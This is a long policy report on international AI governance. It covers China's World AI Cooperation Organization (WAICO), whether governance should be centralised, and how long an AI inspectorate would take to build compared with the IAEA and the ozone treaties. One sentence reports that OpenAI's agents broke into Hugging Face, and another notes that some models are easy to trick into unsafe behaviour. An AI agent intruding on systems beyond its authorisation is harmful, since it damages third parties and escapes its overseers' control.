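In 2023 President Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that stressed national sovereignty and help for poorer countries. In a speech to the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to carry out such ideas. Xi promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026 Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Before the treaty signing on July 16, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

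Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica signed on July 30, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members.

Chinese officials and state media speak of WAICO as if it already exists, which is premature because a signature usually shows only that a government intends to join. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, making China the first of the 38 signatories to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

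Any three signatories can bring WAICO into existence by ratifying, which is a very low bar. The seabed convention needed sixty ratifications. The IAEA needed eighteen, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries, so it could not have opened without some of the governments that mattered most.

So far, the organisation has little more than a host city. It was still settling its leadership after the July signings, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. WAICO also cannot have a regular budget yet, because its council sets the members' contributions and cannot meet until the agreement is in force. In November China was still describing preparations for full operations.

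### What the agreement allows

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal with AI's risks together. Its practical functions are mostly about development. It is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build skills, encourage open-source projects, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also to support the UN's work on AI. Like the UN panel, it covers only civilian uses.

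The organization has two organs, a council of member states that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can set up working groups and admit observers. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The council must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Under these rules, if all 38 founding members ratify, 26 of them would make a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision, which is fewer than half the membership. If only three ratify, two countries could meet and make decisions for the whole organisation. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. That risk will disappear if most signatories ratify soon, but nothing obliges them to.

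Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The scale has ten classes of countries, plus an extra one for the poorest. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. An AI company could therefore help fund WAICO. How much that matters will depend on how strictly the council judges whether money distorts those aims.

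Magliveras describes no power that would let WAICO enter a data centre, stop a training run, or penalise a company or government. Magliveras thinks the organisation could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. But its listed functions are to coordinate members' own rules and build consensus, which is a weak basis for legislation, and a country that dislikes the rules can leave on a year's notice. In practice, WAICO would start as a forum for coordination and a channel for technical help.

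Some Chinese descriptions are more ambitious. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis in which a Chinese research institute expects WAICO to coordinate standards for classifying the risks of large models, run a fund for training and computing in developing countries, and organise joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. The council could probably take up all three, but they are only plans, and the fund would need financing.

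### Who signed, who stayed away, and why

Sixteen of the 37 countries on SESEC's list are in Asia, counting Russia, and 13 are in Africa. Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela joined from Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Georgia and Serbia from Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's land and people. National population figures add up to closer to 40% of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

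The list does not include any member of the G7 or the EU, nor does it include India, Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or South Korea. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are absent even though they belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, and some observers have described WAICO as a BRICS offshoot. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were therefore interested enough to attend but did not sign.

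China is still recruiting members. At a meeting in early November, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited more countries along the Mekong to join, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026). Thailand, whose foreign minister co-chaired the meeting, was the only Mekong country still missing from SESEC's list.

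Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South. Kazakhstan's president said it could become a leading institution in shaping AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

James Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, gives a fuller argument in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). He points out that companies in two countries control most of the computing power and the best models, while jobs will disappear everywhere. Developing countries could supply data, energy, minerals and customers but receive little of the gain. He argues that if Washington and its allies build all the institutions, those institutions will manage the change for their own members and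 leave everyone else with the consequences.

Görgen also mentions a US executive order of June 2026 that took a frontier model off the world market. After that, a government that has built services on an American model has good reason to want another supplier. At the July conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xi has also promised regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI.

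The United States opposes multilateral governance of AI in general, so it needed little further reason to stay out of WAICO, which China leads. At the UN's dialogue in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. WAICO regulates nothing, so this objection would apply only to a stronger version with regulatory powers.

Magliveras thinks the main reason for Europe is that the EU already has binding rules. The EU also ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But a country can take part in both the convention and WAICO, as Georgia did by signing the convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026.

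### A voice for poorer countries or an instrument of Chinese influence

A comparison of fifteen AI agreements and institutions gives some support to the claim that WAICO fills a gap. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored each one on how much its founding documents emphasise various principles. They added the scores for national sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN panel and dialogue 0 and WAICO +2. None of the eight Western-led bodies received the top mark for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. UNESCO and the UN panel and dialogue did, and they are also open to every state, but the researchers describe them as anchored in human rights. WAICO was the only organisation in the sample with open membership, a development agenda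 and no such anchor.

The researchers scored official texts using their own judgement, and four of the five work at Tsinghua. Their formula treats safety and development as opposites, though a country may want both. The study predates the signing, so the researchers rated China's plans rather than the agreement. Their placement of WAICO still looks right, since Magliveras's summary of WAICO's purposes includes ethics and safety but not human rights or democracy.

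The UN bodies' marks and the turnout at the UN's dialogue both weaken the claim that poor countries needed WAICO to be heard. More than four times as many countries sent delegations to the dialogue as have signed WAICO's agreement. WAICO's real advantage over the UN would be practical help, since China has models, engineers and money to offer, while the UN's AI fund is still a proposal.

Critics worry that WAICO's help could also spread China's approach to governing AI. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, collects several experts' views. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, thinks WAICO could make China's approach seem normal without replacing any other institution. It would train officials, set technical standards and build networks, and members could then promote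 the same ideas at the UN. Caster objects most to "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own networks, because in practice it means accepting state control of information. He calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS is more doubtful that WAICO will write important rules. She thinks it mostly combines help that China already gives to individual countries. In her view, it may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI. Norms would then spread through the technology itself. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese model also adopts the developer's decisions about safety and acceptable answers.

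This is plausible, but it isn't unique to WAICO. Chinese open models are spreading because they are cheap and anyone can download them, and American models reflect their developers' choices too. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and Blablová also suggests that WAICO could make AI safer in many countries if it got its members to test models more strictly.

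Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. Whether WAICO divides the world further will depend largely on technical standards. A country can take part in a Chinese training course and still follow rules set elsewhere. But if WAICO's members adopt standards that are incompatible with Western ones, hospitals and ministries will build systems around them, and the incompatibility could be as lasting as that between different countries' electrical plugs.

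Both views of WAICO can be correct, because a country can get useful training from China and also become more dependent on it. WAICO has not yet held a council meeting, so critics and supporters are both predicting what it will do. The first budget should be better evidence than either prediction. If China funds most of it and also chooses the head of the secretariat, other members will find it hard to steer the organisation.

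### Why it was so fast

Members could move quickly because the agreement requires so little of them. They do not have to admit inspectors, change their laws or stop doing anything. They give up nothing in military AI, and they can leave.

The members also had little to argue about, because China had proposed the organization, offered to host its headquarters and invited other governments to join a project whose principles it had already published. The governments most likely to object did not attend the signing. The United States also began the IAEA talks with friendly countries, but the Soviet Union soon joined them, whereas China has not yet had to negotiate over WAICO with its main rival.

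The 355 days also cover only the time to a signature, while the IAEA's 3 years and 8 months ran until its Statute was in force. By that standard, WAICO's founding had taken more than fifteen months when China ratified, and it was not finished. Two more ratifications could come quickly, so WAICO may still be much faster than the IAEA. But most of the difference comes from what the IAEA's members had to accept, and a government that wanted inspectors could not expect to get them at WAICO's pace.

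China gained a head start by moving fast. WAICO has a name, a treaty and 38 founding members, so a country that wants a China-backed forum on AI can now see what one looks like. If the United States later wants to discuss a world organisation, China can reply that one already exists and that the United States can join it.

### Could WAICO become the single office?

The most hopeful precedent for WAICO is the IAEA, which also began largely by offering technical help and became a serious inspector only later, through a separate treaty. WAICO could perhaps develop in the same way. But it would have to add a statutory power to inspect and the membership of both superpowers, which the IAEA had from the start.

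Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, described a much stronger organisation of the same name on Völkerrechtsblog a week after the signing. Set beside the agreement, Huang's design gives an idea of how much governments would have to add:

| Subject | Agreement signed in July 2026 | Huang's design |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Members coordinate their own rules and standards | Binding standards for high-risk AI, including safety tests |
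| Checks | None | Monitoring of compliance, and a facility for testing frontier models |
| Participants | Governments | Governments, plus an advisory council where developers and affected communities have an equal voice |
| Help for poorer countries | Training, joint projects and matching users with suppliers | A technology fund that advanced members pay for, and shared computing power |

Most of WAICO's members could accept stricter checks on frontier AI fairly easily, because they have no frontier developers to inspect. China does have them, and it would have to let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres, which it has shown no sign of wanting. The other members could outvote China in the council, but they joined partly for Chinese technology, and inspectors whom China refused to admit would have almost nothing to inspect.

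Getting the United States to join would be harder than inspecting China, at least while President Trump is in office. Even a friendlier president would probably need the Senate's approval for a treaty with real powers, and the Senate has had the seabed convention since 1994 without approving it. WAICO's aims would also be an obstacle, because its agreement promises a non-discriminatory environment for AI, and China regards American export controls on chips and models as discrimination. American officials would want those controls protected in writing before the United States joined. They would also want a share in running the secretariat, and probably a more neutral home for the inspectors than Shanghai, as the IAEA has in Vienna.

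European governments have fewer objections in principle to a world organisation. They would want its purposes to include human rights, and they would want a place for independent researchers and campaigners, as in other bodies. Only states can be members under the present text, so the EU itself could not join, but the council could admit it as an observer. Observer status would require little of the EU and would let it see how WAICO works before any of its member states signed.

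If the 27 EU countries joined WAICO's 38 founding members, they could block anything they all opposed, so voting should worry Europe less than it might. A disputed decision would need 44 of 65 votes when everyone took part, and the founders would be six short. The EU countries would have much more trouble getting WAICO to adopt something they wanted, such as inspections.

None of this is likely to happen before 2030, which may be too late for limits on training. Some of WAICO's members seem to be looking to other institutions to control frontier AI. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement in July. Two months later, their leaders or foreign ministers signed the appeal asking UN members to explore a new institution for standards and verification.

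## One central body or several

The evidence supports only part of the fourth premise in the case for haste, that the world needs one body with a general mandate over AI. Incident reports, scientific evidence and inspections would work better in one place. But there is little reason to put medical software, self-driving cars and classroom chatbots under the same office, and some risk in doing so.

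### What other treaties suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared subjects that governments have largely put under one organisation, such as trade, with subjects they have spread over many, such as the environment. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, since a central body could take on only a group of linked issues, such as military AI or computing power. All three had backed specialised central agencies for AI the year before, so they did not set out to reject the idea. They weighed six considerations: political power, cost, slowness and brittleness, the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, forum shopping, and coordination.

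A central body can have more political power than several small ones, which Cihon and colleagues count in favour of a central AI body. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash. But the example also shows that a powerful AI office could discourage good rules elsewhere. The ozone treaty's bans on trade with non-members, which helped make it work, date from before the WTO existed, and negotiators today might not dare to propose them. If most of the AI office's members mainly wanted access to AI, as governments' submissions to the UN in 2026 suggest, the rules it discouraged might be safety rules.

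A single body would also cost governments less. They have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, and each may have its own meetings, reports and staff. Poorer countries struggle to keep up. AI is heading the same way, to judge by the calendar that Tanner and colleagues compiled for the summer of 2026. Between June 25 and July 20, a ministry that wanted to follow international AI policy needed people at an American summit in Washington, several overlapping UN meetings in Geneva and the Chinese conference in Shanghai, which is more than many poor countries can staff. Kazakhstan joined three bodies in two months: Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, in June, and a UN-backed commission on AI and the China-led organisation in Shanghai in July.

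Cihon and colleagues list slowness as a disadvantage of a central body. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. AI talks might be slower still, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. But the tariff example mostly reflects the number of governments negotiating, and three specialised bodies with 125 members each would have the same trouble.

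Brittleness is a better objection to a single office. A central body can be hard to reform, as members of the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. It also gives companies one place to lobby, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and some other members had to agree on a substitute among themselves. An AI office that depended on American consent could fail in the same way. Making the office's powers expire unless members renewed them would reduce the risk of keeping a bad design forever, but it would also give a hostile member a regular chance to end the office.

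The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules also counts against centralisation. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains few legal obligations, largely so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left it twice. This trade-off is probably the most serious difficulty for AI, because the countries with the most advanced AI have the most to lose from strict rules. The agreement that 29 countries signed in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization places almost no obligations on its signatories. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start with strict rules and let others join later, or that governments could split a subject into separate treaties so that a reluctant power might accept at least one.

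Having several bodies lets governments take an issue to whichever one suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. Rich countries did this with patents and copyright, moving the talks from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping also helped campaigners against landmines, who gave up on a slow UN forum and had friendly governments negotiate the Ottawa ban outside it. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether it would help or hurt AI governance. It will probably hurt, because the most powerful governments and companies can most easily choose the forum that suits them. In 2020 leading AI firms seemed to prefer the OECD's expert group to UN forums. In July 2026 executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined the UN-backed commission, but its stated priority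 is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, which puts no limits on the firms.

The same uncertainty applies to coordination. A central body makes contradictory rules less likely, but separate bodies sometimes reconcile their rules without one. A patchwork of trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades. Rules on how hospitals or schools use AI might have that long to converge, but limits on training probably don't.

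### What has happened since 2020

Cihon and colleagues left the question open. They thought a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be the better solution, but that a bad one, once locked in, would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together, and fill gaps on their own initiative.

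Few direct contradictions have arisen so far, partly because most international documents on AI are non-binding, as Chesterman points out, and vague promises seldom conflict. This may change. Some participants at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation would together push countries into two camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents.

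Cooperation has gone better, and nobody had to order the groups involved to agree. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 prompted the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which the G20 then used as the basis for its own.

Gaps in coverage are the worst part of the record. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Governments still have no treaty on either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no international body had the authority to investigate.

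A central office created without the consent of the United States and China would have these same gaps, even though the gaps look like an argument for creating one. Governments have left them open because the two countries don't want anyone to limit their most valuable technology. Cihon and colleagues had also warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case centralisation would not solve it.

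### The case for a regime complex

A regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge, governs climate change. It includes a framework convention, the ozone treaties, a scientific panel, several funds and a network of cities. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to be governed in the same way and thinks this suits the subject, because different tasks need different members. Every country should have a say in access to AI, while a deal on advanced chips needs only a few. Governments can also start with informal agreements where a treaty would take years or prove impossible.

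*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance premature. It compares AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one cable fails. It argues that with several forums, others can carry on when one stalls, and governments can see which approaches work.

The comparison with cables has a weakness, because any cable can carry the same message, whereas a discussion forum can't do an inspector's job. Redundancy protects against failure only if at least two bodies can do the same job, and at present no international body can check a frontier developer. The argument for redundancy is much stronger for work such as agreeing on principles or comparing test methods.

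Critics of regime complexes also say that they exclude poorer countries. They can point to the 118 countries that the UN's advisers found outside all seven major AI initiatives. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a paradox, because there are many frameworks but few countries take part in the most important ones. This is a fair criticism of those seven initiatives, but it doesn't prove that the world needs a single body, because one institution among many can still be open to everyone. All 193 countries that were members of UNESCO in 2021 adopted its recommendation on AI ethics that year. A single office could also leave poorer countries with little influence if a few large members paid for it and ran it. Having fewer institutions would still help countries with small delegations, because they would have fewer meetings to attend.

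Another complaint is that companies can choose their regulator by moving to a country with weaker rules. This is a bigger problem for developing AI than for selling it. A company that sells hiring software in Europe has to obey European law wherever it is based, but a developer could avoid limits on training by building a data centre abroad, if it can get the chips there. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on the same limits everywhere or by controlling chip exports. A single international office that can only give advice would do neither.

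### Four alternatives to a world office

Membership of the Council of Europe's convention comes from the Dutch Treaty Database, and that of the Global Partnership on AI from Brookings.

| Body | Members | Powers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 20 states and the EU have signed | Binding duties once in force; a conference of members follows up, with no inspectors | Only the EU has ratified |
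| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | None over companies; members compare methods and test models together | Active |
| Global Partnership on AI | 15 founders, later 29; 44 countries after its merger with the OECD's AI work | None; it produces research and practical tools | Part of the OECD |
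| Altman's proposed forum | None yet | It would set standards, check companies and control access to models | A proposal |

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. None of those member states had ratified it by late October 2026. The Council of Europe says that all G7 members have signed, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues reported that 82 countries had signed, when only ten countries and the EU had. They therefore overestimated how well distributed governance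 was working.

The convention covers public authorities and private companies, as European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains, but governments have a lot of freedom in how they apply it to companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's main duties to companies directly. The EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore face quite different rules in Norway, the EU and Ukraine, even if all three ratified the convention.

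The network of AI institutes grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from its name a year later. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States had also renamed their own institutes. The network's members have technical staff who can test frontier models, and most international bodies lack such staff. But the members' access to the models depends on national arrangements. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements give the other members no right to test the companies' models. China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, was not a founding member of the network.

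The Global Partnership on AI is the best warning for anyone who wants to found a new institution. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as an AI version of the UN's climate panel. The United States blocked it in the G7, then joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Brookings gives three reasons why it disappointed:

- **Control.** Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw nearly all the work, so other members felt that the partnership belonged to its two founders.
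- **Money.** Contributions were small or voluntary, and foreign governments found it almost impossible to pay centres that belonged to Canada and France. Staff left often. Brookings thinks a new body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
- **Purpose.** The experts thought they were there to recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments wanted them only to produce tools for carrying it out.

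Meanwhile, the OECD was doing more useful work on definitions, risk and AI incidents, and the partnership merged with it in 2024. Supporters of a regime complex can fairly say that the system corrected itself, and supporters of a single office can fairly reply that governments spent four years running two bodies with much the same job. But none of the three faults came from having several institutions. A world office could easily have all of them, and a general mandate would make the third more likely.

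Sam Altman's forum would have the most power of the four. Wright's *America First* (2026) reports that Altman, in the Financial Times on July 1, 2026, proposed a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. It could also supervise AI companies. InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026) describes a certification scheme in which countries would accept common rules and companies on their territory would undergo regular checks. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to the most powerful models. Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for a US-led coalition again in September.

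Access to models is leverage, and would work much like the ozone treaties' trade rules. That leverage would be weaker if countries could switch to Chinese models. American leadership has also been harder to argue for since a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market for a time. A country that joined the forum and obeyed every rule would want some assurance that it could not lose access in the same way.

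Altman was also discussing a plan to give the US government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion. This would create a conflict of interest, because the government leading the forum would own part of a company that the forum was supposed to supervise.

### Which jobs belong in one place

Incident reports benefit most from being collected in one place. Serious AI failures are rare in any one country, so a regulator in Chile will learn mostly from failures elsewhere. But the reports are hard to compare if each country defines an incident differently. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, and the OECD has a classification that other countries could adopt. National regulators could still receive the reports and pass them to one shared database. Running it would require common definitions and a small staff, but no authority over governments or companies.

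The case for pooling scientific evidence is nearly as good. In 2026 governments received both the International AI Safety Report, which Britain started, and the UN panel's first report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and participants at the July meeting saw a shared set of risks in the two reports. A country with few AI experts gains little from having to read both. A single panel can be wrong, so some independent checking is worth funding, but universities and national institutes can provide much of it.

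The need for verification is the strongest argument for a single authority. If two agencies kept separate registers of advanced chips, a developer might escape notice by moving chips from one agency's territory to the other's. Companies would rather show their secrets to one set of inspectors than to several. A government is also more likely to accept limits if it knows that the same inspectors are checking its rivals using the same methods. At first, the authority would need as members only the few countries that make advanced chips or train frontier models, above all the United States and China. It could therefore have strict rules without waiting for 190 governments to agree on them.

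Rules for particular sectors should stay with the regulators who know the sector. Chesterman mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that traffic law in many countries makes it an offence to leave a car unattended. Such rules have to change before ships and cars can operate autonomously. The International Maritime Organization and national transport ministries can change them because they know what else the rules are for. An AI office would have to hire its own experts on ships, cars, medicine and banking, and then negotiate with the regulators who already have such experts.

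Enforcement also has to stay local for most uses of AI. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system needs a nearby court or regulator that works in their language and can order the employer to pay. The EU plans to work this way under the Council of Europe's convention. The duties are international, but national authorities will enforce them against most companies through the AI Act, with fines that the Council of Europe cannot impose.

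## What the cases show about speed and timing

An AI office with inspectors would meet a 2046 deadline if governments started before about 2030 and built it as fast as they built the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would miss a 2030 deadline by at least thirteen years. Most of the institutions that governments have created fast enough to meet the 2030 deadline had no real power. The exception is ICANN, which manages the internet's names and numbers, but it took over work that the US government already controlled.

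### The six cases side by side

| Institution | First formal proposal | Signature or vote | Legal existence | First effective control | Use of the technology | Did the United States take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | March 1970 for declared material; 1997 at the earliest for secret programmes | No power reactors in 1953, about 80 in 1970 | Yes |
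| Ozone treaties | 1981 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Mid-1989 | Hundreds of millions of refrigerators | Yes |
| Seabed Authority | November 1967 | 1982, rewritten in 1994 | November 1994 | 2001 for exploration; none yet for mining | No commercial mining, then or now | No |
| ICANN | January 1998 | No treaty | October 1998 | End of 1999 | 3% of the world online in 1998 | Yes, it created ICANN |
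| UN panel and dialogue on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | None intended | About a billion users of AI by 2026 | It voted against appointing the panel |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2025 | July 2026 | Not yet | None intended | About a billion users of AI by 2026 | No; China leads it |

Starting early did not guarantee speed. The Seabed Authority came before its industry and took 27 years to found, while the ozone treaties dealt with chemicals already in use everywhere and gained control of them in less than nine years. If wide use made institutions much slower to gain control, the ozone treaties should have been among the slowest. Wide use may still slow institutions down, since it helped that CFCs could be replaced. But these cases give little support to the idea that an early office gains power faster.

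What governments had to give up explains much more of the difference in speed. The UN's AI bodies and WAICO moved quickly, and they don't require anyone to change a law or admit an inspector. The ozone treaties required cuts in production, and the original seabed convention would have made mining companies sell their technology, so both took far longer. ICANN is the exception because it gained real control within two years while requiring almost nothing of governments.

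American participation seems to matter too. The United States took part in the IAEA, the ozone treaties and ICANN, and all three gained control over at least a large part of what they were meant to govern. It stayed out of the Seabed Authority, which has never authorised a mine and now competes with American licences. The UN panel and WAICO are too new to count, so the pattern rests on four cases. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a powerful country is more likely to join an institution that suits it.

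### Two deadlines for AI

The timing rule can now use real durations. The deadlines are the start of 2046 for rules on how people use AI and, if the faster forecasts are right, the start of 2030 for limits on training. Subtracting the founding and empowering times gives these results:

| Pace | Founding time | Empowering time | Latest safe start for 2046 | Latest safe start for 2030 | Control arrives if governments start in January 2027 |
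|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | 9 months | 14 months | Early 2044 | Early 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Ozone treaties | 8 years | 6 months | Mid-2037 | Mid-2021 | Mid-2035 |
| An existing body that gains power as slowly as the IAEA | None | 12 years 7 months | Mid-2033 | Mid-2017 | Mid-2039 |
| IAEA, declared material | 3 years 8 months | 12 years 7 months | Late 2029 | Late 2013 | Early 2043 |
| Seabed Authority, exploration | 27 years | 7 years | 2012 | 1996 | 2061 |
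| IAEA, secret programmes | 3 years 8 months | Almost 40 years | 2002 | 1986 | 2070 |

An agency that checks what companies and governments declare could be working by 2046, but governments have less than three years to spare. If they waited for President Trump to leave office in January 2029 and then moved at the IAEA's pace, control would arrive in about April 2045. Waiting for a friendlier president would therefore leave just enough time for rules on use, provided that nothing else goes wrong. An agency that could also find secret projects would come more than twenty years too late. A licensing body would be about fifteen years late if it took as long as the Seabed Authority took to award its first exploration contracts.

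No agency with inspectors is likely to be ready by 2030. Governments would have three years to both found the agency and give it its powers, and just founding the IAEA took longer than that. An existing organisation could skip the founding, but at the IAEA's pace it would still not gain control until 2039.

Weaker offices, which would gather evidence or write voluntary standards but control nothing, could meet either date. The UN's panel published its first report 22 months after the UN's advisers proposed creating it, and another body that only gathers evidence could probably report by the end of 2028. Voluntary standards could be ready too, since the International Telecommunication Union and others already write them.

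The ozone treaties suggest that writing the first obligations into the founding treaty can save time. Founding took more than twice as long as it did for the IAEA, but the ozone treaties went from first proposal to first control in about eight and a half years, while the IAEA took more than sixteen. The seabed convention also included its obligations from the start, but the method failed there because the United States didn't want them.

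Governments moved even faster once they had agreed to discuss limits. They began negotiating binding cuts in CFCs in December 1986, and the first limit applied 31 months later. If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and moved at that pace, its first limits would apply in about August 2029. This is the only case here that offers a precedent for worldwide limits by 2030. But the ozone negotiators already had a framework convention and five years of talks behind them, and the US government was asking for deep cuts. An AI treaty would have neither advantage today.

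### Why the real durations are probably longer

These founding times cover only institutions that governments eventually founded. They leave out proposed bodies that never opened, such as Baruch's atomic authority of 1946, Kennan's environmental agency of 1970 and the Global Internet Council of 2005. If an AI agency is as ambitious as Baruch's, the most likely outcome may be that it never opens, and starting early would not change that.

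The dates also depend on judgement, and small changes to them can reverse the advice. Under the stricter standard, the IAEA first had effective control in 1977, which moves the latest safe start for 2046 from late 2029 to about 2022, a date already past.

Only four of the six institutions are old enough to have had much chance of gaining power, and they differ in too many ways to compare neatly. The ozone treaties had American leadership, an alarming discovery and an industry that could sell replacements, all at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most. AI doesn't closely resemble any of the earlier technologies either. The calculations are good enough to rule out some hopes, such as a worldwide inspectorate by 2030 at anything like the usual pace, but too rough for choosing between a start in 2027 and one in 2029.

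### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman thinks that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, the IAEA grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres and Passchendaele. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, similarly expects that fast progress on AI governance may become politically possible only "when the costs of inaction become too great".

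The claim is hard to disprove, because one can find a crisis shortly before almost anything in the twentieth century. ICANN, the UN's AI panel and WAICO all began without a disaster, but Chesterman could fairly answer that none of them is a major change. The IAEA is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the most ambitious plan came within a year of Hiroshima and failed, and the agency itself opened twelve years after the bombing, with modest powers.

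Crises did more for the IAEA once it existed. The Soviet Union came to support its inspections after the Cuban missile crisis, and their scope widened after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Governments had already signed a general ozone treaty when scientists reported the ozone hole, and 28 months later they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. In these cases, the shock strengthened an arrangement that governments had already made. If that is the usual pattern, the better argument for creating an AI office early is that governments could give a weak office more power after a disaster, not that the office will gain power by itself.

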